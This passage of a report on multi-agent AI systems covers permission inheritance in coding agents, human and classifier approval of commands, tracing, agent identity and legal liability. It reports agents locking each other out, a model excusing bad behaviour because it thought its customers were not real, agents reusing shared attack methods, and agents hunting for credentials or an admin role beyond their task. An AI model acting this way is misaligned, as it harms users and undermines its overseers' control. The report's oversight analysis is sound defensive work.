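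The 98% includes truces in which the agents asked for a person as well as those in which they decided for themselves, so it is not the share of runs that ended well for the users. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a mix of models from several companies. Those models might be worse at recognising each other's intentions, or less likely to escalate in the same way.

### How much carries over to live systems?

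Laboratory tests are good at isolating causes. Because Ezaki and colleagues changed only one sentence, they could attribute the extra 30 minutes of travel to the warning. A company that saw the same jam among its own agents would have many possible explanations.

The tests are much less useful for estimating how often these behaviours will occur in live systems. In the migration experiment, Anthropic deliberately created the conflict and gave the agents enough access to lock each other out. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, but doesn't describe the case. In the later vending simulation, agents could report problems to management, but TechRepublic notes that they always got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. Live systems can be set up just as badly, but these results don't show how many are.

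Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 sometimes justified bad behaviour by reasoning that its customers weren't real. It might behave better with real customers, or it might justify the same behaviour in another way.

The best evidence from real markets concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose when both stations in a local pair had adopted such software, but not when only one had. This fits the laboratory finding that the combination of sellers matters. Keppo and colleagues consider pricing by language models too recent to have produced much public data.

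Some real incidents have already occurred involving behaviour other than pricing. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* compares several with Anthropic's experiments. In one incident, OpenAI agents used attack methods that other agents had shared on a message board, and there is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the attack. Such cases confirm that groups of agents can cause harm outside planned experiments on group behaviour, but they can't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the groups that cause no harm.

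A company can learn more about its own risk by testing its agents as a group. A shop that plans to run 50 copies of a support agent could start them all at once in a test version of its system, with the permissions they will have in real use. It could then count how many requests reach the payment service, and repeat the test with different instructions or a second model.

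## Who approves, reviews and answers for what the agents do?

A person who starts one agent can end up responsible for the actions of dozens of others they never see. Coding tools address this by applying the user's permission settings to every sub-agent and sending approval requests to the main session. This works only if the user reads the requests, and the available evidence suggests people often approve dangerous ones.

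### How permissions pass down

In Claude Code, a permission mode determines which actions need the user's approval. A sub-agent normally starts in the main conversation's mode. Its developer can set a different mode, but Anthropic says Claude Code often ignores that setting.

| Main conversation's mode | What happens to the sub-agent's own setting |
|---|---|
| Manual: asks before most edits and commands | It applies, unless it would skip permission checks altogether |
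| Plan: researches without editing | The sub-agent stays in plan mode |
| Accept edits: edits project files without asking | Claude Code ignores it |
| Auto: a classifier (a second model) reviews actions | Claude Code ignores it |
| Bypass: skips almost all checks | Claude Code ignores it |

A parent agent's permissive settings can therefore override a sub-agent's stricter ones. Suppose a developer configures a reviewer sub-agent to ask before every edit. It asks when the user works in Manual mode. But if the user switches to accepting edits for an unrelated job and then starts the reviewer, it edits project files without asking.

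A developer who needs a firm limit can remove the sub-agent's editing tools and shell access, or add a deny rule, which blocks an action in every mode. Anthropic says that Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, while prompt instructions only influence what the model tries to do.

Codex worked much the same way in June 2026. Its sub-agents inherited the user's sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach. A developer could mark one agent as read-only, but OpenAI warned that Codex reapplied any choices the user had made during the session, even if the agent's own file set different defaults.

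Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, has a similar rule for its agents. Handoffs and sub-agents inherit the session's mode, and the user's choice always overrides the agent author's defaults. Docker's reason is that the user may have downloaded the agent from a stranger. The rule protects users from careless authors, but it also lets a careless user remove restrictions that an author chose with care.

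Permissions granted to a sub-agent can also extend to the main agent. If a background sub-agent in Claude Code asks to run a command and the user allows it for the rest of the session, the permission applies throughout the session, including in the main conversation.

### How requests come back up

When a background sub-agent in Claude Code needs permission, the request appears in the main session with the sub-agent's name. The user can refuse that one action without stopping the sub-agent. Codex labels each request with the thread it came from, and the user can open the thread before answering. If no user is available to approve an action that needs permission, Codex fails the action and reports the error to the parent agent. Claude Code denies the action unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it.

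Other agents can't answer for the user. Anthropic adds that a teammate that was refused an action can't get around the refusal by passing the action to another teammate.

Delegation makes this rule harder to apply. Inside a sub-agent, the parent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks as if the user had requested it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as the reason for checking a task before the sub-agent starts, while the task can still be recognised as the parent agent's choice.

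### A file deletion three levels down

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to review an online shop's checkout code. The main agent starts a reviewer, the reviewer starts a verifier for one suspected bug, and the verifier starts a test runner. By default, nesting can't go any deeper. The project folder contains payments-march.csv, the shop's only copy of its March payment records. The test runner mistakes it for old test data and tries to delete it.

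The table follows Anthropic's rules for terminal sessions. The last column shows what would happen if the test runner tried to delete the project folder.

| Mode | Deleting the payment file | Deleting the project folder |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The user gets a request that names the test runner | The user gets a request |
| Accept edits | The file disappears without a request | The user gets a request |
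| Auto | The classifier should block it, and the user gets a notification | The user has two minutes to answer, then Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass | The file disappears without a request | The user has two minutes to answer, then Claude Code refuses |

The "accept edits" mode in the second row also approves several common file commands inside the project folder, including the one that removes files. This may surprise people, because the name doesn't suggest deletion.

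In auto mode, the classifier has several chances to stop the deletion. It checks the delegated task before each of the three sub-agents starts. It then reviews the deletion command, and its default rules block commands that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. If it blocks the command, the test runner gets the reason and can look for another way to do its job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

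In manual mode, the user makes the final decision with little information. The request shows the test runner's proposed action, but the reason for it may be in the verifier's delegation prompt, which the user has never read. A user who doesn't recognise the file should refuse the request or read the transcripts before deciding.

### The plan that nobody reviews

Agent teams have one deliberate exception to these rules. If the lead is in plan mode when it starts a teammate, the teammate can only research until it has written a plan. The teammate then asks the lead to approve the plan, but Claude Code grants the request as soon as it arrives, without review by the lead or the user. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks.

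This seems a poor place to drop the review, because people look at plans much more critically than at individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. When a teammate's plan is approved automatically, the user is left to check only the permission requests. A user who wants to review the approach can have the main session write the plan, which Claude Code asks the user to approve, and then start the teammates.

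### Do people read what they approve?

Most requests are probably harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

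The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Even so, developers would have to be several times more careful than the testers to match the classifier.

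The decline is especially worrying for multi-agent systems, because more agents generate more requests. A user whose agent asks for permission six times an hour reaches 50 requests in just over eight hours, while a user with ten such agents reaches 50 in 50 minutes. It is unclear, though, whether the number of requests or tiredness causes the decline.

Many users have already stopped reviewing each command. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, nearly half of the people using Claude Code in a terminal had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users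 also interrupted Claude more often, in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, which is not necessarily worse supervision than reviewing each command.

#### Letting a model approve instead

In an earlier test, Anthropic gave the classifier 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" is not permission to overwrite the project's history.

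There is also some evidence from real use. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

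A classifier probably reviews routine commands better than most users do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People are more likely to read three requests a day to approve such changes than three hundred requests of every kind.

### How much finished work can one person check?

When people approve fewer commands, they have more finished work to review. Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Vorwerck works for Anthropic and bases the article on three customers. One of them, the self-driving company Nuro, runs research agents overnight and has people review the resulting pull requests in the morning.

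Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If a developer used to produce 20 a week and colleagues need half an hour to review each one, that increase would add about two and a half hours of review a week.

| Increase in output | Pull requests per week | Hours of review |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 20 | 10 |
| 25% more, as with auto mode | 25 | 12.5 |
| Six times as many, as Cursor reports for heavy users of Projects | 120 | 60 |

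In the last row, one developer's agents produce more than a full week's work for a reviewer. The team would have to review faster, review less or let agents do some of the reviewing. Cursor's pull requests may well be smaller than average, which would reduce the load.

A similar pattern appeared before the current generation of multi-agent tools. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reported in 2025 that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests and that review times rose by 91%. This is a correlation across the vendor's customers, so AI may not have caused all of the increases.

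Direct evidence on how many agents one person can supervise is harder to find. A rough upper limit comes from a calculation that researchers use for people who supervise robots:

number of agents = 1 + (time an agent works alone) / (attention it then needs)

If each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can keep five agents busy. If checking the work properly takes ten minutes, the number falls to three. The real limits are probably lower, because agents often need attention at the same time and people lose time switching between jobs. Groth had to keep stepping into individual threads, which is only one practitioner's experience but is consistent with this calculation, since an orchestrator can handle routine questions and still leave those that only a person can answer.

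### What a trace has to show

Investigating a failure in a multi-agent system requires a record of the instructions agents gave each other, as well as of the harmful action. Suppose the test runner did delete the payment file. Its tool call would show that it ran the command, but the delegation prompts might show that the verifier had told it to "clear out old test data" without saying which files. Blaming the test runner would leave that vague instruction in place.

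| What the shop wants to know | What the trace needs |
|---|---|
| Which agent deleted the file? | A unique identifier for the agent, and the time, tool call and result |
| Why did it do that? | The delegation prompt at every level, and each parent's identifier |
| What did it know? | Its messages, the files it read, its model and the version of its instructions |
| Who allowed it? | The permission mode, and whether a person, a rule or a classifier approved the action |
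| Whose access did it use? | The account and the credential, though not the secret itself |

Claude Code stores much of this. Anthropic says each sub-agent has its own transcript file, labelled with an identifier, which is more reliable than a name because a new agent can take over an old agent's name. But Claude Code deletes these transcripts after 30 days by default. If a shop discovered the missing records while preparing its annual accounts, the transcripts that explained them would be gone too, unless it had changed the setting or kept copies.

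Even a complete trace shows only the order of events. To find out whether the verifier's wording caused the deletion, the shop could run the job several times with the original instruction and several times with a clearer one, then compare how often the test runner deletes the file. One run of each wouldn't be enough, because the same agent can act differently each time.

When agents from several companies work on the same task, each company usually keeps its own trace, so a shop's trace won't show how a bank's agent reached its answer. If both companies attach the same case number to their records, an investigator can at least link them later.

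### Whose account does the agent use?

Outside systems need to identify which agent is acting, but at present they may identify only the user. If a Claude Code sub-agent uses a server the user has already connected, such as GitHub's, it shares the parent session's connection. GitHub's records would then presumably show the same account whether a change came from the main agent, the test runner or a script either of them wrote.

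Shared accounts also give agents more power than they need, as in the ServiceNow demonstration. Agents may also look for more access without being asked. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another case, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

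A better arrangement would give each agent its own identity and a short-lived credential that covers only its task. Part of the machinery already exists. OAuth is the common standard that lets one program act for a user on another service without having the user's password. An extension to it from 2020, called Token Exchange, lets a credential name both the user and the program acting for them. The credential can also list earlier programs in the chain:

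```
user:             developer at the shop
acting now:       test runner
acted before it:  verifier, reviewer, main agent
```

GitHub could then let the developer delete files but stop the test runner from doing so. The extension treats the earlier names as information only, so a service bases its decision on the user and the current actor. A service that wanted stricter rules for agents started by other agents would need more than this extension.

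The cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026 on how organisations could identify agents, limit their access and record what they do on someone's behalf. The centre also asked for comments on a possible demonstration project. NIST started a wider initiative on standards for agents the same month. The concept paper is an early proposal, so a company can't yet cite it as evidence that its agents are properly identified.

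### Who is legally responsible?

An agent can't pay compensation, so responsibility falls on people and companies. The first time someone starts an interactive Claude Code session with bypass mode enabled, Claude Code displays a warning and prompts them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. Their acceptance might matter in a dispute with Anthropic, but it can't take away the rights of a customer who never saw the warning.

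Courts have heard few cases about AI agents, and even fewer about groups of agents from different companies. The closest rules cover chatbots, AI in general and defective products.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply just as well to a company whose reply was written by the last agent in a chain.

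California has put a similar principle into law. Since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another company was more at fault, and the law leaves open how to divide the blame among the system's makers and users.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and the maker of a defective component can be liable too. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

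The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work, so it would not help with most of the accidents in this shop. A customer who was charged twice has lost only money, and the payment file is business data. Claims for these losses would depend on contracts and national law.

#### Deployer, developer or both?

The deployer, here the shop, chose to use agents, gave them access to payments and earned money from the sale. It can limit refunds, keep traces and put a person in charge of large decisions. The customer knows who the shop is but may be unable to find out which companies supplied its agents. These are strong reasons for letting customers claim from the deployer.

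A small shop can't inspect or retrain a model. If a fault in the model makes thousands of shops' agents issue wrong refunds, the developer can fix it once for everybody, and liability gives it a reason to do so. Developers also choose the defaults, which few users change. But a developer can't foresee every use, and it would be unfair to make it pay when a shop has switched off the safeguards. Broad liability might also lead developers to withhold useful features.

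When more than one party is responsible for a loss, one of them may be unable to pay its share. Suppose a customer loses £10,000, and a court finds the shop 50% responsible, the company that built its billing agent 30% and the bank 20%. If the builder has gone bankrupt, someone else has to cover its £3,000 share or the customer goes without it.

| Rule | Customer receives | Who bears the builder's £3,000? |
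|---|---:|---|
| Each company pays only its own share | £7,000 | The customer |
| The customer can claim everything from any company | £10,000 | The shop, the bank or both |

The second rule seems fairer to customers, who had no say in how many companies took part, but it is harder on a company that made a small mistake and whose partner is bankrupt. It also gives each company a reason to choose its partners carefully and to agree in advance on insurance and access to each other's traces.

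The most workable arrangement is probably for the customer to claim from the shop, and for the shop to recover what its suppliers owe. The customer then wouldn't have to trace the fault through five agents. The shop still would, and without the delegation prompts and approval records it may end up paying for another company's mistake.
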